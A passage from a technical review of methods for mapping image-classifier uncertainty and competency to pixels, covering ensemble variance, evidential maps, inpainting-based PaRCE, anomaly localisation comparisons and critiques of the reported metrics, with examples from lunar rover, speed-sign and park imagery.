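| Average | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Variance | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The two predictions are 2 above and 2 below their average, so their variance is 4. Feature 1 contributes 3 to both models, so its variance is 0. Feature 2 contributes 2 and −2, so its variance is 4. The covariance between the two features' contributions is 0, so the method assigns all the uncertainty to feature 2. The average explanation, by contrast, attributes the prediction entirely to feature 1.

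With more features, the result is a table with one entry for each pair. The diagonal entries are the variances of single features' contributions, and the others show whether two features together increase the networks' disagreement or offset each other. If two models have weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) and the input is (1, 1), both predict 3, but the features contribute different amounts in each model. Each feature's contribution has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance of −0.25 appears twice in the table, so the entries sum to zero.

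To get one number per pixel for a heat map, we can keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, or also divide each covariance equally between its two features. Bley and colleagues found that the diagonal alone worked better, although it leaves out part of the uncertainty. They suggest that the interactions are valid only near the original input and become unreliable as the test removes more features.

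The evaluation used seven tabular datasets, removing features in order of their attribution and measuring how quickly the variance fell. The area under this curve, where lower is better, averaged 0.269 for the diagonal version with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a standard way to pass a network's output back to its inputs. Applying LRP directly to the variance gave 0.288, approximate Shapley values 0.303, and a plain gradient 0.482. Most of the improvement over the gradient comes from LRP, and the covariance adds a little more.

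Their experiment on photographs is closer to our question. They trained five networks to classify celebrities' faces as male or female, leaving out every picture with eyeglasses, and did the same for hats. When a test image contained the omitted item, the maps marked it as a main source of uncertainty. After further training on the omitted pictures, those regions contributed much less to the uncertainty. This is good evidence that variance can point to unfamiliar content. But Bley and colleagues examined only the 100 images whose uncertainty fell most after the extra training, so we don't know how often the networks' predictions had agreed on images with an unfamiliar hat.

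The method also cannot attribute uncertainty to features with a value of zero, since zero times any weight is zero. If black pixels have the value 0, a black ladder may contribute nothing. Bley and colleagues had this problem with electricity price data and solved it by giving the networks several shifted copies of each feature, such as 1 − x and 1 + x, so that at least one copy was always nonzero.

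### Missing and conflicting evidence

Entropy is high both when a model has no evidence for any class and when it has strong evidence for several. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate map for each situation. It uses evidential deep learning, in which a single network gives each class a non-negative amount of evidence e. With K classes, S is the total evidence plus K. The belief in a class is e/S, and the *vacuity*, or missing evidence, is K/S. The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1.

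| Evidence for three classes | Beliefs | Vacuity | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities and therefore the same entropy, but only the first lacks evidence. The second has high *dissonance*, or conflict between classes.

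Both maps start from an explanation map for each class, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For missing evidence, Jeong and colleagues multiply each class map by the belief in that class, add up the results and subtract the sum from 1. For conflicting evidence, they take every pair of classes with beliefs above 0.1. At each pixel, they multiply the average of the two map values by a measure of how equal the values are, which gives the smaller of the two. If the cat map has 0.8 at some pixel and the dog map has 0.6, the average is 0.7, the equality measure is 0.857 and their product is 0.6. They then multiply this product by the average belief in the two classes. The conflict map marks pixels with high values in both class maps, much like the insecurities of Wang and Vasconcelos.

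In a photograph of a cat, the network's belief was 0.35 for cat and 0.37 for dog, with a vacuity of 0.28 and a dissonance of 0.70. The conflict map marked the face and upper body. Another photograph showed a parachutist above the Statue of Liberty. The training set had no class for statues, and the network assigned a belief of 0.47 to parachute and 0.33 to church, apparently because the statue resembles a spire. Vacuity was only 0.21, while dissonance was 0.65.

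The two kinds of uncertainty may call for different responses. When evidence is missing, an engineer can collect training images of the unfamiliar content, and until then a robot should treat the region as unknown. When evidence conflicts, a closer look from another angle might resolve the conflict, or an operator could choose between the two classes. More training images may not help if the classes look alike. But this distinction can mislead. The statue belonged to no known class, yet its uncertainty appeared mainly as conflict, so an operator who had to choose between a church and a parachute would have no right answer.

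A more basic problem is that the map of missing evidence can make the astronaut, the sky and the ordinary ground look the same, as *VOICE* does. Suppose the network's belief in crater edge is 0.95, and the class map is 1 on the rim and 0 elsewhere. The map of missing evidence is then 0.05 on the rim and 1 everywhere else, even though vacuity for the whole image is at most 0.05.

Jeong and colleagues tested the maps by deleting pixels, and found that removing those with the least missing evidence increased the uncertainty more than removing those with the most. They take this as confirmation, but the same would happen with any map that was high wherever the class evidence was low, since deleting the evidence for a label makes the model less certain. They also ran this test on correctly classified images with the highest beliefs, where there was little uncertainty to explain. The conflict maps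 had the expected effect in most cases, but only five digit images and 33 brain scans had any conflict to test. The figures for one brain scan contain an error, since two beliefs of 0.49 and 0.36 and a vacuity of 0.37 add up to 1.22 instead of 1.

In a further test, they rotated a handwritten 9 by up to 180 degrees. Missing evidence stayed high throughout, while conflict peaked at angles where the digit began to resemble another. For these tests, the network had been trained to treat randomly rotated images as maximally uncertain, so its response to a rotated 9 doesn't tell us how it would respond to a new kind of object.

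Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their method computes the beliefs once for the whole image and then spreads them over the pixels. They suggest dividing the image into 50 to 100 segments and evaluating each separately, which would require one pass through the network per segment. This would resemble Pohland and Tomlin's masking method and presumably have the same problem with mostly blank images.

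### When the networks agree about something unfamiliar

Every method that attributes entropy or variance to pixels needs some entropy or variance to attribute. The networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same images and choose among the same classes, so they can make the same mistake. If they all give crater edge a probability of 0.99 when an astronaut is in view, the total entropy is close to zero, and so is the epistemic part, which can't exceed the total. The contributions along Perez and colleagues' path then add up to almost zero, as do the pixel values in UA-Backprop's map.

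A Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty can stay low far from the training data, even when the data are simple. Antorán and colleagues trained one on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. Its epistemic uncertainty should have grown in every direction away from the points, but it grew only vertically and stayed low far to the left and right.

In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) provide a test on real images. They trained a Bayesian network to detect fake videos of faces, each time leaving out the fakes made by one of five programs, and then tested it on those fakes. Predictive uncertainty is the total entropy, and model uncertainty is the epistemic part.

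| Program left out of training | Accuracy | Predictive uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 97.75% | 0.074 | 0.036 |
| Face2Face | 91.25% | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Neural Textures | 70.92% | 0.252 | 0.151 |
| FaceShifter | 46.75% | 0.246 | 0.142 |
| FaceSwap | 18.25% | 0.193 | 0.090 |

The network was wrong about more than four in five of the FaceSwap fakes, yet its model uncertainty was lower for them than for the Face2Face fakes, which it nearly always classified correctly. The uncertainty still gave some warning, since it averaged only 0.018 on real videos and fakes from programs the network had trained on. But Kose and colleagues also make pixel maps from the derivative of the entropy, and on average a map of a FaceSwap image would reflect less model uncertainty than a map of a Face2Face image, even though the network made far more mistakes on FaceSwap.

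The lunar results are consistent with this, since the ensemble detected unfamiliar objects far less reliably than PaRCE. For a rover, the cases an ensemble misses are the dangerous ones, and tests of these maps mostly leave them out. Antorán et al. explained roughly the most uncertain 20% of their test data, and Wang et al. and Bley et al. also selected images for high or changing uncertainty. This selection is reasonable for judging explanations of uncertainty, but it can't show how often the maps would fail to mark an unfamiliar object.

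CLUE might still mark the astronaut, because an autoencoder trained only on empty scenes would probably leave her out of the first decoded image. The map would then be correct because of the autoencoder and would not reflect the classifier's uncertainty.

The diagonal of the covariance table might also help, since it can be positive even when the total variance is zero, as in the example where both models predicted 3. Networks that agree on the label may still respond differently to the astronaut. But they may also respond differently to familiar ground, so we would have to compare the values with those on ordinary images. Bley and colleagues didn't test this.

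A more direct solution is to use the same methods to explain competency instead of uncertainty. Attribution along a path from an image the model is certain about to one it is uncertain about works for any differentiable score, including competency. The high-competency counterfactuals from Pohland and Tomlin's later work can often serve as the reference images. The contributions would add up to the whole drop in competency, including the part due to an object that every network in an ensemble had confidently mistaken for terrain.

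## Finding unfamiliar regions by trying to reconstruct them

Pohland and Tomlin's fifth method starts from the pixels, whereas the methods described so far start from a number, such as competency or entropy, and trace it back to the pixels. They hide one region of the image, have a network fill the gap, and compare the result with the original. A network trained only on images of an empty moon will probably replace a hidden astronaut with ground, which looks nothing like her.

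Filling gaps in this way is called inpainting, and the method has five steps:

1. Divide the image into segments.
2. Set every pixel of one segment to 1, which is white.
3. Pass the altered image to an autoencoder that learned to restore missing segments from the same images as the classifier.
4. Measure the reconstruction loss, averaged over the pixels of the missing segment only.
5. Put the segment back and repeat with the next one.

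Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the loss is the squared difference in brightness. If the network's guess for a patch of ordinary ground is off by 0.1, the loss is 0.01. If it fills in a white suit of brightness 0.9 with ground of brightness 0.4, the loss is 0.25.

In the July 2024 version, Pohland and Tomlin rebuilt the image from the feature vector the classifier uses for prediction and gave segments with a high loss a high dependency score. They tried several loss functions and kept the ones that performed best.

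### When the error is misleading

The loss measures how poorly the network predicts a region from its surroundings, so a familiar region with fine detail, such as a hedge, can have a high loss. If half the leaf pixels have a brightness of 0.2 and half 0.8, the guess with the lowest squared error is 0.5 everywhere, which gives a loss of 0.09. If a plain concrete wall of brightness 0.6 stood in the same place, the same guess would give a loss of 0.01, so the familiar hedge would score as nine times as unfamiliar as the wall.

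Inpainting researchers know this problem well. *Image Inpainting using Block-wise Procedural Training with Annealed Adversarial Counterpart* (2018) notes that squared error does not correspond well to what people see as similar, and *Image Inpainting via Conditional Texture and Structure Dual Generation* (2021) notes that pixel-by-pixel loss captures high-level semantics poorly. Both papers therefore use a perceptual loss, which compares the activations of a second, already trained network. Under this loss, one arrangement of leaves should be close to another. Pohland and Tomlin suggest trying other loss functions but don't mention this one.

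Speed limit signs are difficult for another reason. If a black digit forms its own segment, setting it to white leaves an empty disc, which doesn't show whether the missing digit was a 3, a 5 or an 8. Where half of the plausible digits have ink, the network's best prediction is mid-grey, with a squared error of 0.25. Even an ordinary 3 therefore has a substantial loss. An unfamiliar digit, such as a 2, has a larger loss only if its strokes pass through places where the familiar digits have little ink.

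The opposite failure happens when new content, such as the gravel in the park, resembles what the network fills in. The reconstruction is then close to the original image, so the loss stays low and the method misses the region.

### From an error to a regional competency

PaRCE turns these losses into a regional competency map, an image that gives each segment an estimated competency between 0 and 1. Pohland and Tomlin follow roughly the same procedure as for whole images, but fit the distributions to the losses of segments from the holdout set and choose z again. On the lunar images, they found that most familiar regions scored close to 1 and most unfamiliar ones close to 0.

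The classifier labels images, not segments, so the class probabilities in the formula presumably come from the whole image. If so, they are the same for every segment in the image, as are the means, standard deviations and z. Within an image, a segment with a higher loss therefore always gets a lower competency, and the calibration only determines how low.

This causes problems when an image contains both smooth and rough content. Suppose sky segments usually have a loss of 0.002 and rocky ground 0.03. An antenna against the sky with a loss of 0.015 is far outside the normal range for sky, but the map would still show it as more familiar than the rocks. Fitting a separate distribution for each kind of segment could solve this if the system could tell sky from ground.

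### What the probability of being correct means for a region

An image has only one label, so the probability that this label is correct can't be 98% in one corner and 5% in another. The values on a regional map must measure something else.

Pohland and Tomlin calibrate the map against "segment prediction accuracy", a term in their plots that they never define. They may have counted a segment as correct if the classifier labelled the whole image correctly. This would give more weight to images with many segments. If the classifier mislabels a rocky scene with 60 segments and correctly labels a plain one with 20, its accuracy is 50% by image but 25% by segment. Unfamiliar objects would also get odd results. If the classifier correctly labels the ground in most images with an astronaut at the edge, most astronaut segments would count as correct, and a perfectly calibrated map would give them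 high scores.

Showing the classifier each segment alone and checking the label would be a poor alternative to reconstruction. The classifier has never trained on isolated segments, so its accuracy on them would be weak evidence of how it performs on whole images. A segment showing an astronaut would also have no correct terrain label.

In their navigation paper, Pohland and Tomlin instead describe the regional method as estimating the probability that regions are unfamiliar to the model, which fits the calculation much better. A regional score of 0.05 means that the network reconstructed the segment much worse than it reconstructs ordinary segments. Calibration puts this familiarity measure on a convenient scale but doesn't turn it into the probability of a correct label.

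### A map made without the competency score

The reconstruction method finds unfamiliar regions rather than the regions responsible for the competency score, because no step measures how the score would change if a region were different. Pohland and Tomlin acknowledge that the method is independent of the competency metric, whereas their other four methods depend on it directly. If an engineer replaced the competency score with a completely different one, the July 2024 reconstruction map would stay the same.

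They assume that low competency depends more on segments with a high loss. This is plausible for the astronaut, but it is a hypothesis about the classifier that the loss can't confirm. A sticker on a speed limit sign would have a high loss even if it didn't affect the classifier's output. The worn crater rim from the earlier example would have a low loss because the network was trained on many rims, even though the rim is the reason the classifier's competency is low. An operator would see a low score for the image but nothing marked on the map.

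Replacing each marked segment with the network's own fill, the fix suggested earlier for perturbation, would test the link. The test takes one extra evaluation per segment, and a rover that only needs to steer around unfamiliar objects can skip it.

### How anomaly localisation works

Anomaly localisation also aims to find regions that differ from the training images, mostly defects in factory products and abnormalities in medical scans. Pohland and Tomlin compared PaRCE with seven anomaly localisation methods published between 2019 and 2022, and divided the field into three families.

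**Reconstruction.** These methods rebuild the image and mark the places with large errors, as PaRCE does. GANomaly belongs to this family.

DRAEM adds artificial defects to normal images and trains a network to mark them. It works best when real anomalies resemble the artificial ones.

**Embeddings.** These methods usually take features from a network that has already learned from a large, general photo collection. Each feature vector describes a small patch of the image, and the methods differ in how they decide whether a patch is normal:

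- PaDiM fits a Gaussian distribution to the training features at each position in the image and measures the Mahalanobis distance of a new patch from it.
- PatchCore stores training features from all positions and measures the distance to the nearest one.
- Student-teacher matching trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the first network's features on normal images. The student has had no practice on unfamiliar content, so its features should differ there.
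- Reverse distillation also uses a student, which has to rebuild the features from a compressed version.
- FastFlow learns a probability distribution over the features and marks unlikely ones.

PaDiM compares sky with sky as long as the horizon stays at about the same height, so it should avoid the problem with the antenna. But because it compares patches by position, it may mark a familiar tree that appears where the training photographs usually show grass, whereas PatchCore would accept the tree anywhere.

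### The comparison with PaRCE

Each cell gives the AUROC for separating unfamiliar pixels from pixels in in-distribution images, followed by the false positive rate at 95% true positives.

| Method | Lunar | Signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANomaly | 0.58 / 91% | 0.55 / 80% | 0.53 / 93% |
| DRAEM | 0.68 / 97% | 0.62 / 85% | 0.51 / 95% |
| FastFlow | 0.97 / 15% | 0.77 / 78% | 0.83 / 72% |
| PaDiM | 0.98 / 7% | 0.86 / 42% | 0.84 / 73% |
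| PatchCore | 0.59 / 83% | 0.50 / 100% | 0.51 / 98% |
| Reverse distillation | 0.95 / 10% | 0.62 / 79% | 0.77 / 72% |
| Student-teacher | 0.95 / 33% | 0.69 / 72% | 0.92 / 39% |
| PaRCE | 0.98 / 6% | 0.89 / 54% | 0.74 / 94% |

On the lunar images, PaRCE and PaDiM are practically tied. Pohland and Tomlin repeated this comparison in their navigation paper, where PaDiM had the slightly higher AUROC (0.984 against 0.976) and PaRCE the slightly lower false positive rate (5.3% against 5.6%). On the signs, PaRCE ranks pixels a little better overall, but PaDiM raises fewer false alarms at the strict threshold. On the park images, PaRCE flags 94% of the familiar pixels in order to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones, and student-teacher matching is clearly better.

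PaDiM takes about 0.025 seconds per image, compared with 0.12 to 0.30 for PaRCE, and doesn't need a segmentation algorithm. Pohland and Tomlin prefer PaRCE partly because its scores lie between 0 and 1, while PaDiM's ranged from 0 to about 30 on the lunar images. But PaRCE's conversion to a 0-to-1 score only requires a number that is higher for unfamiliar content, so we could convert PaDiM's distances in a similar way.

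### Some of the figures contradict each other

PatchCore has an AUROC of only 0.59 on the lunar images, but Pohland and Tomlin also report a KS distance of 0.94, the highest of all the methods. These can't both describe the same scores. A KS distance of 0.94 means that some threshold flags a share *t* of the unfamiliar pixels and a share *f* of the familiar ones, with t − f = 0.94. If we pick one pixel of each kind at random, the threshold puts them in the right order with probability

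t(1 − f) = (t − f) + f(1 − t)

This can't be less than t − f, so the AUROC must be at least 0.94. The park figures for PatchCore, a KS distance of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.51, are impossible for the same reason.

Pohland and Tomlin attribute PatchCore's false positives to the wide range of its scores on familiar pixels, but a wide range can't make the AUROC lower than the KS distance. A typing error is also unlikely, because the navigation paper has almost the same pair of values (0.936 and 0.592). In their appendix, Pohland and Tomlin explain that the measures compare pixels, but not whether they pooled the pixels of all images or processed the scores differently for each measure. Until someone recomputes these figures, PatchCore's low AUROCs are not good evidence against it.

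The other contradiction affects most of the methods. Pohland and Tomlin also compared unfamiliar pixels with familiar pixels from the same OOD images. This comparison matters more to a planner, which has to choose between parts of one scene. A KS distance also sets an upper limit on the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − KS)² / 2

Several of the reported values exceed it.

| Method and dataset | KS distance | Highest possible AUROC | Reported AUROC |
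|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM, signs | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| PaRCE, park | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PaDiM, park | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Student-teacher, park | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The AUROCs in this table are identical to those for pixels from in-distribution images, so the familiar pixels may have come mostly from those images in both comparisons. The AUROCs for whole images seem to have the same problem. If the KS distances are right, all of these methods are worse at finding the unfamiliar part of a park photograph than a reader would conclude from their AUROCs. By KS distance within the same images, PaRCE is the best method on the lunar images (0.87, against 0.80 for PaDiM) and on the signs (0.52 against 0.43), but one of the worst on the park photographs.

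Pohland and Tomlin suspect that the segmentation algorithm causes PaRCE's trouble in the park. It may contribute, but their July 2024 reconstruction method used the same algorithm and flagged 79% of the unfamiliar park pixels and 26% of the familiar ones, a gap of 53 percentage points. PaRCE's widest gap is 16. The July 2024 figures are averages over images, so the two aren't fully comparable, but the difference is large enough to justify looking for other causes. The newer network may be worse at filling in foliage, or the conversion to competency, which is more lenient for some classes than others, may have changed the ranking of segments from different images.

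### Anomaly localisation in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods do extremely well on the field's standard benchmark, MVTec AD, which according to *Multi-AD* (2026) has 5,354 images in 15 categories, such as bottles, screws and carpet, with 73 types of defect. *SubspaceAD* (2026) reports a pixel AUROC of 98.2% for both its own method and AnomalyDINO. Both use features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, without training it further. AnomalyDINO searches for the nearest stored features, much like PatchCore, which *GaugeDefect* (2026) still lists among the most influential baselines of its kind.

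The other approaches remain competitive. *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network* (2026) reports 98.3% for a student-teacher method, and *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 97.3% for a reconstruction method. Some reconstruction methods, including *SwinAD* (2026), rebuild a network's features instead of the pixels. This could help with the hedge, since features can describe foliage without recording the position of every leaf.

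These methods may not work in a park, even if they score 98% on factory images. As *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) explains, each MVTec AD category is a separate dataset with one kind of normal object, so a method never has to learn trees, grass and sky together. *MambaADv2* (2026) shows example anomaly maps for varied everyday photographs, which are closer to what an outdoor robot sees.

Results on medical images are much weaker. *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested PatchCore with features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Its pixel AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83, but its average precision, roughly the PPV averaged over thresholds, was only 0.09 to 0.32. On one of the three image collections, about nine in ten flagged pixels were false alarms even at the best threshold, a rate that would make a rover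 avoid much safe ground.

Methods that judge each patch separately also have trouble when every part looks normal but the combination is wrong. In *Flownomaly* (2026), the anomaly map for a cable with two swapped wires is essentially empty, because each wire looks normal on its own. The method in *Learning local and global prototypes with optimal transport for unsupervised anomaly detection* (2025) had an AUROC of 97.3% for detecting defective images on MVTec AD, but only 78.9% on MVTec LOCO, a benchmark that includes such logical anomalies. The 20 km/h sign is similarly difficult because nearly all of its parts are familiar.

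## How accurately the maps find unfamiliar regions

Pohland and Tomlin ran their five methods on the lunar, speed limit and park images, compared the maps with their hand-drawn labels of unfamiliar pixels, and averaged the results over each set. In the table, TPR is the share of unfamiliar pixels flagged, and TNR is the share of familiar pixels not flagged. The last row gives results for the average of the gradient and reconstruction maps, which they tested only on the park images.

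| Images | Method | Accuracy (%) | TPR (%) | TNR (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar | Cropping | 71.3 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 1.54 |
| | Masking | 84.0 | 33.1 | 93.0 | 0.15 |
| | Perturbation | 83.5 | 29.7 | 92.6 | 0.12 |
| | Gradients | 82.2 | 51.3 | 87.6 | 0.07 |
| | Reconstruction | 96.2 | 88.9 | 98.8 | 0.08 |
| Signs | Cropping | 22.2 | 54.4 | 21.1 | 24.27 |
| | Masking | 47.6 | 20.3 | 48.4 | 5.17 |
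| | Perturbation | 83.8 | 32.2 | 85.5 | 5.16 |
| | Gradients | 84.0 | 61.0 | 84.9 | 0.32 |
| | Reconstruction | 92.2 | 58.1 | 93.4 | 0.11 |
| Park | Cropping | 37.8 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 0.26 |
| | Masking | 34.5 | 29.0 | 43.6 | 0.30 |
| | Perturbation | 37.7 | 22.5 | 67.1 | 0.33 |
| | Gradients | 77.1 | 81.1 | 69.5 | 0.13 |
| | Reconstruction | 75.6 | 79.4 | 73.8 | 0.05 |
| | Gradients and reconstruction | 80.1 | 90.3 | 62.3 | 0.18 |

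Reconstruction is the most accurate method on the lunar images (96.16%) and the speed limit signs (92.19%). On the park images, gradients are slightly more accurate than reconstruction (77.13% against 75.56%), and averaging the two maps raises the accuracy to 80.09%. Pohland and Tomlin conclude that reconstruction is the most promising method overall, but that gradients have merit because they show more directly which pixels the competency score depends on.

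The run times come from a 2.3 GHz quad-core processor. Masking and perturbation take about 0.15 seconds on the lunar images and more than five on the speed limit photographs, presumably because the photographs are larger and have more segments. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 70 metres while perturbation produced one map, but only 1.5 metres while reconstruction did. Pohland and Tomlin say that both of their preferred methods need around 0.1 seconds or less, but gradients, one of the two, took 0.32 seconds on the speed limit photographs.

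### Allowing for the size of the unfamiliar region

Accuracy depends on how much of the image is unfamiliar. If p is the unfamiliar share of the pixels, then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

and we can solve this for p:

p = (TNR − accuracy) / (TNR − TPR)

For reconstruction on the speed limit signs, this gives (93.43 − 92.19) / (93.43 − 58.14), or 3.5%. The same calculation gives between 3.1% and 3.6% for the other four methods. A map that marked every pixel as familiar would therefore miss the digit 2 entirely but still be about 96% accurate on the signs, better than all five methods.

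The formula is exact for a single image but only approximate here, because the published rates are averages over many images. It becomes unreliable when a method's two rates are close together, as they are for cropping and reconstruction on the moon. The rates for the other three methods imply that about 15% of the lunar pixels are unfamiliar. A map that flagged nothing would then be about 85% accurate, and only reconstruction is more accurate than that. In the park, most of the results imply that about 65% of the pixels are unfamiliar, so a map that flagged everything would be about 65% accurate.

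Balanced accuracy removes this dependence by averaging the true positive and true negative rates. A map that flags everything, nothing or a random selection scores 50%. Pohland and Tomlin don't report balanced accuracy, so the figures below are calculated from their per-image averages.

| Method | Lunar | Signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 71.5 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
| Masking | 63.0 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
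| Perturbation | 61.2 | 58.9 | 44.8 |
| Gradients | 69.5 | 72.9 | 75.3 |
| Reconstruction | 93.9 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Gradients and reconstruction | | | 76.3 |

Reconstruction now ranks first on all three image sets, but it leads by a wide margin only on the lunar images. Its lead over gradients on the sign images shrinks from eight percentage points to three. On the lunar images, cropping rises from last place to second because it finds 70% of the unfamiliar pixels.

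Averaging the two maps raises accuracy in the park because the combined map flags more pixels, both familiar and unfamiliar, and two thirds of the pixels there are unfamiliar. If only 15% were unfamiliar and the maps flagged each kind at the same rates as before, the combined map would be less accurate (67%) than the gradient map (71%) or the reconstruction map (75%). A robot that has just reached the edge of a new area would be closer to this case.

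Five of the balanced accuracies are below 50%, which means that the method flagged familiar pixels more often than unfamiliar ones. All five come from cropping, masking and perturbation. The gradient method uses the same competency score and does much better on the same images, so the cause is more likely the unnatural look of the altered images than the score.

Even reconstruction produced many false alarms on the signs. On average, only 26% of the pixels it flagged belonged to the digit 2.

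### The unstated threshold

The ranking can also change with the threshold, which is the dependency score above which a pixel counts as flagged. Pohland and Tomlin don't state how they chose it, although they have released their code.

On the lunar images, masking finds 33% of the unfamiliar pixels and leaves 93% of the familiar ones unmarked. The figures are 51% and 88% for gradients, and 70% and 73% for cropping. A single map could produce all three pairs of rates at different thresholds, so we can't tell from these results which method is best.

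Reconstruction's lead is more secure on the moon, where it finds 89% of the unfamiliar pixels and flags only about 1% of the familiar ones. Gradients would need a stricter threshold to flag so few familiar pixels, and they would then find even fewer than their current 51% of the unfamiliar ones. On the signs and in the park, reconstruction finds slightly fewer unfamiliar pixels than gradients but also raises fewer false alarms. A stricter threshold alone could explain that difference. The AUROC, which Pohland and Tomlin used in their later work on PaRCE, would settle whether it does.

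The researchers don't mention a separate set of labelled images for choosing the grid size, the fill and the reconstruction loss. If they used the test images to choose these, the results are somewhat optimistic. They also don't report how much the results vary between images or between training runs, so a gap of one or two percentage points means little.

### Why the methods miss some regions

On the signs, only the diagonal stroke and the flat base of the 2 distinguish it clearly from a 3. Four of the methods give each segment a single score, so if the digit forms one segment, the familiar upper curve dilutes the effect of the unfamiliar strokes. This also makes the 58% true positive rate of reconstruction hard to interpret, because the method could be finding the whole digit in 58% of the photographs or about 58% of the digit in each.

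Some of the false alarms on the signs may be reasonable, because the labels count even the background as familiar. By those labels, reconstruction wrongly flags about 6% of the image, nearly twice the area of the digit. If part of this is a building or vehicle unlike any in the training data, flagging it is correct.

In the park, the gradient and reconstruction maps each miss about a fifth of the unfamiliar pixels, including much of the gravel, while the average of the two maps misses a tenth. This may be because the two methods miss partly different regions, or because the combined map has a lower effective threshold.

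Gradients had trouble finding dark lunar structures, more likely because the classifier's features respond to them much as they respond to shadows, so that the competency score hardly depends on them, than because segments were merged. If reconstruction used the same segments, merging can't be the main cause, because reconstruction finds 89% of the unfamiliar pixels. Reconstruction can still find a dark structure if the hidden area should have contained sunlit ground, because the network then fills in bright pixels where the image has dark ones.

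Even so, poor segments limit how accurate any scoring method can be. Suppose a ladder covers 600 pixels, and the segmentation algorithm puts 400 of them in their own segment but merges the other 200 with 1,000 pixels of shadow. Even a perfect scoring method would have to either miss a third of the ladder or flag all 1,000 pixels of shadow. Pohland and Tomlin suggest using a segmentation algorithm designed for the setting.

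We could measure how much accuracy the maps lose because of the segments by giving each segment the hand-drawn label that most of its pixels have, then comparing this ideal map with the hand-drawn labels. If the ideal map were 98% accurate on the signs, better segments would hardly help, and the scoring methods would have to improve instead. Pohland and Tomlin don't report such a test.

### Testing whether a map finds the responsible region

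The hand-drawn labels would be the same for any classifier trained on the same images, even though one network might respond strongly to an astronaut and another hardly at all. The results are therefore rather poor evidence of how well the maps find the regions responsible for incompetence. The averages also include every test image, including any with a high score, where there was nothing to explain.

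A deletion test would come closer to measuring responsibility. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the usual version for predictions, called pixel-flipping, in which the class score should fall quickly as the tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels. The blurring tests for uncertainty maps, which Schiller and Chiaburu also use, work in the same way. For competency, the score should rise:

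1. Rank the segments by dependency score.
2. Replace the highest-ranked segment with a realistic fill and recompute the competency score.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original segments remain.
4. Average the competency scores from all the steps.
5. Repeat the test with the segments in random order, and compare the averages.

Suppose an image has ten segments, and one shows an astronaut. Replacing that segment raises the competency score from 0.19 to 0.86, and replacing any other segment changes nothing. A map that ranks the astronaut first gets an average score of 0.86. One that ranks her fourth gets 0.66, because the score stays at 0.19 for the first three steps. Random orders average 0.56. If replacing the astronaut didn't change the score, every map would get the same result, however well it marked her.

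The raw result is hard to judge without a random order for comparison. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied a deletion test, where lower scores are better, to prediction maps. One network's maps scored 0.221, far better than the 0.480 for random pixels. Another network's maps scored 0.544, worse than the 0.508 for random pixels.

The deletion test can also give a poor map a good score. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that some methods did well on the test even though they located objects badly. Deleting the grid-like patterns in their maps apparently disrupted the prediction without removing the relevant regions. A competency score is probably especially sensitive to such artefacts. The test would also favour perturbation, because perturbation ranks segments in much the same way. Using a different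 fill for the test would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

The lunar simulator could avoid fills by rendering the same scene with and without the astronaut. The difference between the two competency scores would be the effect of her presence, including her shadow. We could then check whether a map of responsible regions gives her a high dependency score when this difference is large and a low one when it is small, as it should. If the scene also contained a ladder, rendering it with both objects, with each alone, and with neither would show whether each object keeps the score low on its own.

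### Whether OOD detectors answer the right question

Every method except reconstruction relies on the competency score's estimate of whether the image is in-distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier can't reliably show this. Feature-based methods test whether the image's features are far from those of the training images, and confidence-based methods test whether the classifier is uncertain which known class to choose. Neither test shows whether the image comes from a different distribution.

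Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

They divide the errors of feature-based methods into two main kinds. Sometimes the features don't contain the necessary information. To measure this, they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar images to train on. Even with features from a very large DINOv2 model, the classifier's error on one difficult pair of photo collections was more than 5%. In other cases the features contain the information, but irrelevant features obscure it when the distance is computed from all of them. Keeping only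 the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse, so nobody could choose them in advance.

If an astronaut leaves no trace in the classifier's features, neither painting her out nor differentiating the score can reveal her. Reconstruction is less exposed to this problem because it compares the network's prediction with the actual pixels. However, Li and colleagues also criticise generative models, which learn what familiar data look like. In their simplest example, familiar and unfamiliar values follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values rates values near 0 as the most typical, including the unfamiliar ones there. By our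 calculation, its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left rates every larger value as less typical and reaches 0.92.

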